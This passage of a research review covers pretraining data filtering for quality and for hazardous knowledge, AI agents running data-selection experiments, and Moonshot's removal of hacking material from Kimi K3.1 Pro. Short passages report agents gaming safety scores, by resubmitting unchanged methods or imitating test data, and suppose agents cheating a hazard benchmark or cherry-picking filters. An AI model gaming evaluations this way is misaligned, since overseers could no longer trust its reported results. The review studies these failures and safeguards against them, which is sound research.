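where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of training tokens. For each model size, they estimated how large a pool could be before raw text stopped winning, under a rule about how long developers train. One rule was 600 tokens per parameter, and the other was four passes through the pool. Both gave a straight line on logarithmic axes, and both lines predicted that raw text would beat RefinedWeb on the full pool at about 10³⁰ operations.

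The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two training runs would be very different. By the formula above, four passes through 240 trillion tokens at 10³⁰ operations imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute implies about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 passes. Each line also rests on at most five points, one per model size, and some of those come from runs that stopped before raw text had outperformed filtered text. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested.

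Present training runs are far smaller. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The projected crossing point is 2,000 times higher. An informal estimate on the LessWrong page *my picture of the present in ai*, based on how many chips a company might have used, puts Anthropic's newer Mythos at about 10²⁷, which would halve the gap. Epoch AI also finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take

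ln(2,000) / ln(5) ≈ 4.7 years

from Grok 4, which means about 2030. Mohri and colleagues cite a more cautious forecast of 10²⁹ operations by then, a tenth of what they think is necessary. Data-centre capacity gives another sense of the distance. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, that site would need roughly 18 years to perform 10³⁰.

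Quality filters should therefore stay useful for several years, and Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering still matters when compute is scarce. Laboratories may want to loosen their filters well before they want to remove them.

### How the compute slowdown is measured

Rathi and Radford calculated their slowdowns, 7,000-fold for token removal and 30-fold for document filtering, using six unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its training compute, with both axes logarithmic, and got a nearly straight line. They then took a filtered model, found the compute at which the line reached the same medical loss, and compared it with the compute used to train the filtered model.

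Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute reach losses of 4.0, 3.4, 2.9 and 2.5 on medical text, and that a filtered model trained with 1,000 units reaches 3.4. An unfiltered model needs 10 units to reach the same loss, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100.

The slowdown figure shows how small an unfiltered model would have to be to predict medical text as poorly as the filtered one. It does not show how much extra compute the filtered model would need to match an unfiltered model of the same size, which would probably be more. Rathi and Radford trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. For token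 removal, the equivalent unfiltered model would have only about 22 million.

The smallest model in the unfiltered series, at 61 million parameters, used about 900 times less compute than the largest, so the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend line below the smallest model tested. It is safer to conclude that the slowdown was at least several hundred-fold and still growing.

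The slowdown grows because filtered models improve more slowly. If unfiltered loss falls as *aC*⁻ᵅ and filtered loss as *bC*⁻ᵝ, with β smaller than α, then

slowdown = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, for example, a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows. A developer worried about weapons cares about what the model can do, so a slowdown of 7,000 would be little reassurance if the filtered model still performed as well as a dangerous unfiltered one.

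### What noisy labels do

Medical text is easier to label than many dangerous subjects, so Rathi and Radford tested what happens when a classifier is worse than theirs. Their best one agreed with the autoencoder's labels on 89 per cent of tokens. They flipped a random share *r* of its decisions, which gives an error rate of

error = 1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*

The labels have an error rate of 11 per cent with no random flips and about 19 per cent with one decision in ten flipped. The experiment included models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. The slowdown dropped sharply with the first small increases in error and then levelled off, so a laboratory with a good classifier has the most to lose from slightly worse labels. Random flips let through a sample of every branch of medicine. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes and might let through all the text on one narrow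 topic while blocking the rest, a case the experiment does not cover.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford tested this by masking increasing shares of the tokens. Stricter filters brought larger models closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine, though they also lowered performance on all subjects.

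This remedy depends on the same ability that Mohri and colleagues observed in larger models, which need a smaller amount of good text to learn a subject and are better at finding that text among bad text.

### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the hazard trend holds outside ordinary language. Protein language models are trained on chains of amino acids instead of sentences, and developers release most of them openly. Some developers have already excluded viral sequences from their training data for safety. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens, using Meta's ESM-2 design. The forget domain was viral proteins.

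They compared unfiltered data with four exclusions, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1 per cent of the 49.5 million sequences. The wider ones removed viruses of all animals, plants and other complex organisms (0.26 per cent), then all viruses (0.9 per cent), then all viruses and similar proteins from other organisms (4.8 per cent). They trained 3-billion-parameter models only on the unfiltered data and with the two widest exclusions.

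The table gives results for the three largest sizes. Contact prediction means guessing which distant parts of a protein touch, and mutation prediction is scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. The last column shows how much compute it took to restore a filtered model's ability to predict viral proteins by fine-tuning it on viral sequences.

| Parameters | Loss of precision in viral contact prediction (points) | Loss of correlation in viral mutation prediction | Compute to recover (10¹⁸ operations) |
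|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.58 | not significant | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 1.70 | 0.068 | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 2.80 | 0.124 | 14–24 |

The damage from filtering grew with model size, as it had in medicine, again because the unfiltered models improved more. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in correlation on viral mutations, while those trained without viruses gained 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues also report that Roland and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

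The protein result is weaker evidence than its consistency suggests. The team trained each model only once, and most of the effect came from retroviruses, the viral family that the unfiltered models predicted best. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the loss in ability to predict viral sequences, and they were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. The models were also trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, which probably understates the effect, since the gap at 650 million and 3 billion parameters was still widening when training ended.

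Undoing the exclusion was also cheap, at 47 to 79 dollars of computing for the largest model, although the cost rose with model size. Rathi and Radford had found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining to regain medical knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

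The models of 650 million and 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins were slightly better at contact prediction on other proteins, by 0.73 and 0.60 points. The statistical test compared proteins, not repeated training runs, so the gain may be due to chance. If it is real, a team selecting data for capability would also want to drop the viral proteins.

### One explanation for both trends

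The two trends look opposed mainly because the developers want opposite things. In both cases, extra compute helps a model trained on the full corpus more than one trained on the filtered corpus. As compute grows, a quality filter therefore eventually produces a worse model than no filter, and a model trained with a hazard filter falls further behind the unfiltered one in the forbidden subject.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple linear model of their own result. Training text mixes several tasks that a model can tell apart, and a model of rank *r*, which stands for its size, has room for about *r* of them. Apart from unavoidable noise, the lowest error it can reach is

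σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the tasks in descending order. Tasks are stronger when they are more common in the text. Suppose that junk has strength 3, grammar 2 and chemistry 1. A model with room for two tasks learns junk and grammar, and its error is 1² = 1. Removing the junk makes room for chemistry. A model with room for three learns everything, so removing the junk gains nothing.

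The same reasoning covers hazard filters, though Mohri and colleagues do not apply it to them. If the developer removes the chemistry text, the model will not learn chemistry, however much capacity it has. Real subjects overlap more than the tasks in their analysis do, which may be why filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, though slowly.

They also work out when a filter could still help a very large model. Suppose that a share *p* of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer, and that a filter keeps a fraction *c* of the correct text and *w* of the incorrect. The model's probability of the right answer becomes

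*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*)

The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the false text than of the true text, however messy either looks. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had the language model GPT5-mini judge them. For college biology, they found on average 2.67 pages that supported the right answer and 0.17 that contradicted it, so *p*, the share that supported it, is about 0.94. Even a perfect filter could raise *p* by only 0.06. A filter that kept 2 per cent of the true pages and 4 per cent of the false ones would lower it to about 0.89. The check covered only four subjects, chosen because they contain rare keywords, and it would miss errors on topics where the web is mostly wrong.

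### Small samples, loss scores and leaks

The DCLM filter left only 14 million of the sample's 670 million tokens, so a large model may have done worse on the filtered text because it ran out of new text. When Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered version to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, raw text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. They also point out that the same shortage arises at full size. By the usual rule of thumb, DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are too few for a model of a trillion parameters, even allowing for repetition. A small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the whole of Common Crawl. They do not expect this difference to change the conclusion, but they did not test it.

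Another weakness is that the evidence relies mainly on loss. Results on three question-answering tests showed roughly the same trend but were much noisier. The tests were easy because models this small would fail harder ones, so there is no direct evidence for a test such as MMLU. Mohri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering loss on good text. A developer who cares about benchmarks might therefore keep filtering for longer than loss alone would justify.

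In the hazard experiments, loss probably exaggerates the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours token filtering, because the method works by changing the loss on the filtered tokens. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on the exams, which confirms that they had lost medical knowledge but does not confirm a 7,000-fold slowdown.

The most serious objection to the hazard trend is that a filter lets through more dangerous text as the corpus grows. If a filter catches 98 per cent of four million dangerous documents, 80,000 remain, and a corpus ten times larger would leave 800,000. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could eventually reverse, with very capable models learning from the few examples that slip through or from search results supplied in a prompt. They found no reversal up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their largest models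 were trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, and so on about 30 times as many leaked tokens. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safeguards for openly released models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. They add that a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models proved ineffective, but model cards often omit how much text a developer removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was scale or the filter itself.

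Leaks matter less if knowledge of one subject does not spread to others. Maiwald and colleagues found that excluding some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model barely affected its predictions for the rest. But when they fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory data for non-viral proteins only, it made up 63 per cent of its original deficit on viral mutations. A model can therefore regain part of an excluded skill from data that the filter would have allowed.

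### Which lessons keep their value

These results could reduce what a capability team gains from hazard research. Much of the likely gain comes from threshold curves, but if a laboratory eventually trains on everything, it no longer needs to know where to set a threshold. Token filtering might also become less useful for removing junk from otherwise good pages, because large models seem able to learn from those pages without it.

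That inference is reasonable about the direction but weak about the timing. The direction holds across several model sizes and two kinds of deliberately added junk, and a simple theory supports it. The date depends on an extrapolation over a factor of 24,000 and on compute 2,000 times that of the largest known run. Until then, laboratories still need to choose thresholds, and it may be most useful to know how fast the best threshold loosens as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues that derived a rule for this in models of images and text. Mohri and colleagues did not test data weights, synthetic text or post-training, all of which large developers use. Knowing which text is rich in chemistry could still help a laboratory decide how often to repeat it.

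Findings about excluding text seem more likely to hold as models grow, because extra compute cannot easily replace text that a model was never trained on. The trend has appeared in medicine, in proteins and, according to Maiwald and colleagues, in another set of language models. But the largest model in these studies had 5 billion parameters, and none of the studies involved text as rare and as hard to label as real weapons knowledge.

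Growth in compute may make research on hazard filters that spare harmless pages more useful to capability teams, because a laboratory short of text would have a commercial reason to want such filters. They would, however, preserve capability the laboratory already had rather than help it gain more.

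## Experiments in which AI agents do data-selection research

Finding out how far to loosen a quality filter, or how much harmless text a hazard filter can keep, takes many small experiments. In 2026 several teams let AI agents run such experiments. The goal was a more capable model in four of the studies and a safer model in one. None involved filtering weapons knowledge out of pretraining text.

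### The loop and its score

An agent here is a language model that can write programs, run them and read the results. It repeats six steps:

1. The agent reads the task and its notes on earlier attempts.
2. It writes a program that selects some of the available text.
3. It runs the program to produce a training set of a fixed size.
4. A training script that the agent cannot change trains a small model on this set.
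5. A test script, also off limits, scores the model.
6. The agent compares the score with earlier ones and revises its program.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), a public program in which agents rewrite the training code of a small model while the data stay fixed, follows the same pattern. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, apply it to data and write the agent's aim as finding the program *f* that maximises

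*J*(Train(*f*(*D*, *B*)))

where *D* is the pool of text, *B* the number of documents the program may select, Train the fixed training recipe and *J* the score. A developer who wanted a hazard filter could leave everything in this formula alone except *J*. For general ability, *J* is a single number, such as average accuracy on a set of tests. For hazard removal it has two parts:

*J* = (fall in the forget domain's score) − λ × (fall in the retain domain's score)

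Suppose filter A lowers accuracy on biothreat questions by 10 points and on ordinary biology by 1, while filter B lowers them by 12 and 4. The score is the first drop minus λ times the second. If λ is 1, A scores 9 and B scores 8. If λ is 0.2, A scores 9.8 and B scores 11.2, so the agent would build on B instead. Without the penalty for lost accuracy on ordinary biology, the agent could succeed by ruining the model, because a model trained on gibberish would also do badly on the biothreat questions.

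Unlearning studies already measure both hazardous and general knowledge, as *ICCU* (2026) does with WMDP and MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between forgetting hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability, and concludes that a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence that a method removed only the hazardous knowledge.

### A search through 400 billion tokens

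Meng, Srikanth and colleagues worked with ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that Nvidia had already filtered and balanced. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix had cut training time by 27 per cent. The contest uses only about the first 2 per cent of the corpus, and the team asked whether an agent could select a better subset of about that size.

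They built AutoData on AIDE, an earlier program in which a language model writes code, runs it and refines the versions that score well. The agent could select documents by four kinds of feature:

- length, and how often the text repeats its own phrases
- one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as a news article or an advertisement
- perplexity under a small Qwen model
- for part of the corpus, a larger model's counts of false claims, reasoning steps and faulty steps.

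None of these would reliably identify a page on weaponising anthrax, so a developer searching for a hazard filter would probably have to add a feature, such as the score from O'Brien and colleagues' classifier.

To test a candidate program, the team trained a GPT-2-style model of 125 million parameters on 0.42 billion tokens of the selected text. They did this four times with different random seeds, and each run took ten minutes on one H100 chip. A search of 200 steps took about 133 chip-hours. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each ran one search for the lowest loss on held-out ClimbMix text and another for the highest score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. The six searches produced 1,200 programs and used about 800 chip-hours. This is 1 per cent of what the FineWeb ablations used, though the searches trained far smaller models.

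The best program for loss fills a third of its budget at random. It gives other documents the score

score = diversity + fluency × (diversity + 1)/2 + length + density

Diversity and fluency each run from −1 to 1. The length term penalizes documents that are unusually long or short, and the density term penalizes those with an unusual number of characters per token. The program multiplies fluency by a factor that rises with diversity, so that it doesn't reward text that is easy to predict only because it repeats itself. A document with fluency 0.9 gains 0.09 from its fluency if its diversity is −0.8, and 0.72 if its diversity is 0.6. The program then corrects for topic and format, puts the candidates into groups of three, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the highest-scoring document in each group.

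The team compared the two best programs with a random sample of ClimbMix and three human-designed methods. The table shows loss on held-out text in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| AutoData, searched on loss | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
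| AutoData, searched on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
| DCLM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

Both AutoData programs beat RegMix, the perplexity filter and the DCLM classifier at every size, but so did the random sample. AutoData's lead over random selection was 0.1 per cent at 125 million parameters and disappeared at 1.3 billion. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over every baseline up to 897 million parameters, but this relies on taking the better of the two programs at each size. The program found by searching for low loss was slightly worse than random selection at 897 million. On CORE, the program found by searching for a high CORE score got 0.273 at 1.3 billion parameters and the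 random sample got 0.261, but the difference was within the noise.

The test favoured random selection because the held-out text came from ClimbMix. A random sample already had the same mixture of subjects and styles, and any strong preference for one kind of document made the training text less like the test text. This may be why the winning programs depart only mildly from random selection. The one found by searching on CORE, for example, fills half its budget at random.

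Luck may also explain some of the gain. In a further experiment, GPT-5.5 searched with different sets of features, and with every set its best program beat random selection by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. If each search ran for 200 steps and single scores varied as much as those of random samples, picking the best of 200 random samples would give a lead of about 2.7 standard deviations.

### Good at running experiments, weaker at choosing them

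Agents have gained more where the starting pool left more room for improvement. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on a benchmark called Curation-Bench. In its main task, an agent selects 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 questions and answers about images. A fixed script fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, on those examples and tests it on eight benchmarks. An automatic check rejects any selection that overlaps with the test questions. Each agent had three sessions of ten attempts, and the score from its best attempt counted as its result for the session.

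| Training data | Average score | Share of full-data gain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 at random | 31.9 | 37 |
| 10,000, Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 48 |
| 10,000, ICONS (human-designed) | 33.3 | 54 |
| 10,000, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54 |
| 10,000, LESS (human-designed) | 33.6 | 58 |
| 10,000, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 | 100 |

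The most informative comparison is with LESS, a data attribution method that estimates each example's influence on the test tasks. A general-purpose agent with no special method matched LESS with a similar amount of compute, as LESS's selection step takes about as much as ten agent attempts. The agent did better still on a smaller task, pretraining a model to match pictures with captions. Claude Code's selections scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for the whole pool.

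The agents ran their experiments reliably, and fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed because of the agents' own errors. But they tried a narrow range of ideas. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the collections that made up the pool, then spent most of its remaining attempts adjusting the proportions. Kang and colleagues counted a new kind of strategy in only two of the ten attempts. Giving the agent a list of strategies, or optional summaries of research papers, changed its written plans but did not raise its best score.

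Requiring the agent to adapt a published method into working code on each attempt had more effect. It tried a new kind of strategy in two thirds of attempts, up from about a quarter. The best session reached 34.9, higher than ICONS scored with 100,000 examples. In that session, the agent chose examples the model predicted badly, then dropped the worst as probable noise. But the results varied widely, from 32.6 to 34.9. A different rule, requiring the agent to cite evidence from its own earlier runs, lowered the average to 32.9. Kang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for pretraining mixtures, mathematics and code, or wherever evaluation is less reliable.

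Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, found a similar weakness in agents that had to produce training data as well as select it. Four agents each tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tests, with a budget of 16 hours and 500 dollars of training per attempt. The final model beat the original in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and test, and did worse in the other four. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, where the score rose from 12 to 46 per cent.

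The agents also learned little from their own results after finding a good one. They beat their first valid attempt in 14 of the 24 combinations. In 23 they kept searching after reaching their best score, and in 18 of those their last attempt scored lower. Each combination had only one run, and most tests used 100 tasks, so the scores are noisy. One model scored 64 per cent during the search and 52 per cent when the team retested it on the same tasks.

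In a side experiment, the Kimi K2.6 model tried to improve a copy of itself. Its first scored attempt reached 8 per cent on a hard software test and its best reached 22 per cent, below the original model's 33 per cent. The best attempt came from a training run that changed almost nothing, so noise or a fault in the set-up may explain part of the shortfall.

### Judging text without training on it

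Training a model for every candidate is the slow step in the loop, and *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The data are trajectories, step-by-step records of coding agents repairing software. The filter consists of rules written as code, a rubric that a language model applies to each trajectory, and a formula that combines the results into one score.

To evaluate a filter, a language model looks at two trajectories and decides which would be more useful to train on. It sees each pair twice, in both orders, and its preference counts only if it chooses the same one both times. The filter's concordance is the share of these pairs that it ranks the same way, with half a point for a tie:

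concordance = (pairs ranked as the judge ranked them + ½ × ties) / all judged pairs

A stronger model then reads examples of pairs that the filter ranked wrongly, along with the judge's reasons, and revises the filter. The system adopts a revision only if it raises concordance by more than the expected noise on a fixed set of pairs that the revising model never sees.

Kim and colleagues used the finished filter to choose 1,000 of 4,286 trajectories and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model solved 64.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.7 per cent when trained on 1,000 random trajectories and 63.1 per cent when trained on 1,000 chosen by handwritten rules. With a second pool of 17,220 trajectories, the results were 56.5 per cent for the filter, 52.9 for random selection and 54.4 for the rules. The filter's selection from the first pool also gave the best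 result in a model three times larger, at 74.3 per cent compared with 72.7 for random selection. The improvements over the next-best method are small, and the error margins don't include variation between training runs because they come from testing each trained model three times.

The saving was clearer, since the search evaluated 45 candidate filters, while a rival method that trained a model for each candidate evaluated 3 and cost 3.5 times as much. Concordance also seems to track usefulness. It rose from 0.845 to 0.912 between the third round and the end of the search, while the share of problems solved rose from 62.4 to 64.0 per cent, with a small dip on the way.

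A hazard team could use the same system by asking the judge which of two pages would teach more about making a pathogen dangerous. The team would then not need to train a model until the end. But agreement with a judge may not predict the result of training. At Anthropic, for example, the classifier that scored best on test documents made a poor filter.

### Agents with a safety objective

The published study closest to having AI agents search for a filter for hazardous training text is about post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing results and code. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

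Their score has the same two parts as a hazard filter's. The first is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each safety test:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. The second part is a pass-or-fail check on three tests: MMLU, a mathematics test and an instruction-following test. It rejects a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of the three lies entirely below the original model's.

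This check is lenient. If both models answer 1,000 questions and score around 50 per cent, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the intervals separate only when the scores differ by about six points. A hazard filter that lowered general-knowledge scores by six points would be a poor one, so a search for hazard filters would need a stricter check with more questions.

On all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed remedies, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training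 data that imitated the test.

### Swapping the objective

No published study seems to have measured whether the code or experience an agent gains on one objective helps it with another, but there is some indirect evidence. In MetaCurate, a search that began from one generic criterion reached a concordance of 0.912, and one that began from a careful handwritten filter reached 0.916. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and the ideas did not help. If agents gain so little from a good starting point, a few hundred steps of hazard research might give them little advantage in a search for useful text. However, agents in Curation-Bench did better with prior work when the rules forced them to implement it.

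Researchers could settle the question with an experiment that divides agents into four groups and gives every agent the same pool of text, training script and number of steps.

| Group | First 200 steps | Next 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | none | general ability |
| Hazard first | a filter for a forget domain | general ability |
| Ability first | general ability | general ability |
| Tuning first | the learning rate, with fixed data | general ability |

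The forget domain could be medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's work. The ability-first group would show the largest head start that experience can give. The tuning-first group would show how much of a head start comes from knowing the training script rather than from learning about data.

The result would be the number of steps saved. If fresh agents needed 90 steps to reach a given score and hazard-first agents needed 60, then 200 steps of hazard research would have saved 30 steps of capability research, or 15 per cent of the steps spent on hazards. If tuning-first agents needed 65, only five of the 30 saved steps would come from lessons about data.

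Agents suit this experiment better than people do. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the model's parameters did not change between attempts and each attempt began a new session, so an agent could carry over experience only in files. Researchers could give later agents the code without the notes, or the notes without the code, and see which mattered. This test would not cover experience passed on when a developer trains its next model on records of the agents' work.

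The recipes themselves would probably transfer badly to hazard filtering. AutoData's best programs fill a third or a half of their budget with randomly chosen pages, which does no harm in a corpus where most pages are good. But a hazard filter that let through a random third of the corpus would let through about a third of the dangerous pages. Techniques for scoring, sampling and measuring noise would transfer more easily.

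The experiment would need many repetitions. In Curation-Bench, sessions by the same agent varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With 18 sessions in each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of

0.3 × √(2/18) = 0.1

so researchers could detect a difference of 0.2 points, half of Claude Code's lead over ICONS. If searches like AutoData's needed as many repetitions, the four groups would use about 16,800 chip-hours, a fifth of what went into the FineWeb ablations. A large laboratory could afford that easily.

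### Which search is easier to automate

General ability is quicker to measure. AutoData's loss measurement took ten minutes and varied by about 0.0002 between training runs, so an agent could detect small improvements. CORE accuracy was far noisier at the same model size. A random sample scored 0.104, with a standard deviation of 0.0125. The advantage is therefore limited to loss on ordinary text, which only partly measures what developers want. In AutoData's results, the program with the best loss at 125 million parameters did not have the best CORE accuracy.

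An agent can learn almost nothing about a filter from a small model's accuracy on questions about weapons. A 125-million-parameter model would probably score close to 25 per cent on WMDP with or without a filter. On the 868 questions of the stricter biothreat set, a score from random guessing has a standard error of 1.5 points. An agent could instead use models as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, but each training run there took about 23,000 times as many chip-hours as one AutoData step.

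Measuring loss on the forbidden subject avoids much of this difficulty. Rathi and Radford could already measure the effect of filtering on medical loss in models of 61 million parameters, and an agent could use loss on threat-related papers in the same way. However, a model that predicts virology papers badly may still know something dangerous. WMDP is also an indirect measure, though the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls such tests the most mature tool for measuring knowledge that would help someone develop weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge. Choosing the wrong general test produces a slightly worse model, which the developer can notice by using it, but a developer may not learn that a hazard test was wrong until somebody misuses the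 model.

Hazard removal has its own advantages as a research task for agents. A filter that works has a large effect, whereas AutoData's agents were looking for a gain of 0.1% in a corpus that people had already improved. Experts can also agree, without training a model, that a page describes how to culture a dangerous virus, so a search like MetaCurate's has definite judgments to match. Whether a page is useful for training is a vaguer question, and a judge's answer is harder to check.

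General ability still looks like the easier objective for an unsupervised agent, because the hazard score is easier to cheat. A model can score points on WMDP from cues such as answer length, so an agent could lower the score by removing text that teaches a model to use these cues, while leaving the biology in place. It could also try 200 filters and report one whose damage to harmless subjects went undetected by chance. A laboratory could guard against both by hiding some hazard questions and some harmless subjects from the agent, and by training a pair of large models to test the last few candidate filters.

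## What developers disclose about their own filtering

A laboratory can hide test questions from its AI agents and check the agents' filters itself. Outsiders depend on what the laboratory publishes, and companies that release large models have published far less about hazard filters than academic and non-profit teams. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published an unusually direct comparison of how well its new model could hack with and without security material in its training.

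### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. According to Maier's summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. It traced the rise to security text that had ended up in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement-learning exercises.

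Moonshot removed both from the version it released but kept the general coding tasks. According to The Indian Express, the company aims not to release an open-weight model that is better at hacking than any existing model.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. The scores in the table come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, except for one from Moonshot's results table, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The last column is an inference from the scores.

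| Model | Score (per cent) | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5 | 19 |

All five scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks. If it had 42, all five models would have to have solved an even number of them. With 21 tasks, the 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro amounts to two tasks. If the versions were equally good and differed on two tasks, both differences would favour the same version half the time. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the test is too small to establish its size. A score of 19 out of 21 also leaves little room for improvement, so a harder test might show a wider gap.

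K3.1 Pro solved 12 more tasks than K3 without the removal and 10 more with it. The rise is much too large to be chance. On these figures, the removed material accounts for about a sixth of the 12-task improvement.

### What outsiders can check

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets users modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore test the released version or train the missing material back into it. Hardware is a serious obstacle, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 after heavy compression. Outsiders can't check the 9.5 points, because they can't test the unfiltered version.

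Moonshot also reported scores on ExploitBench, a test that government evaluators have used. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent, compared with 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 91.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. These scores support the claim that the model trails the best closed ones. An ExploitBench score for the unfiltered version would have been a useful check on the in-house result, but the table doesn't include one.

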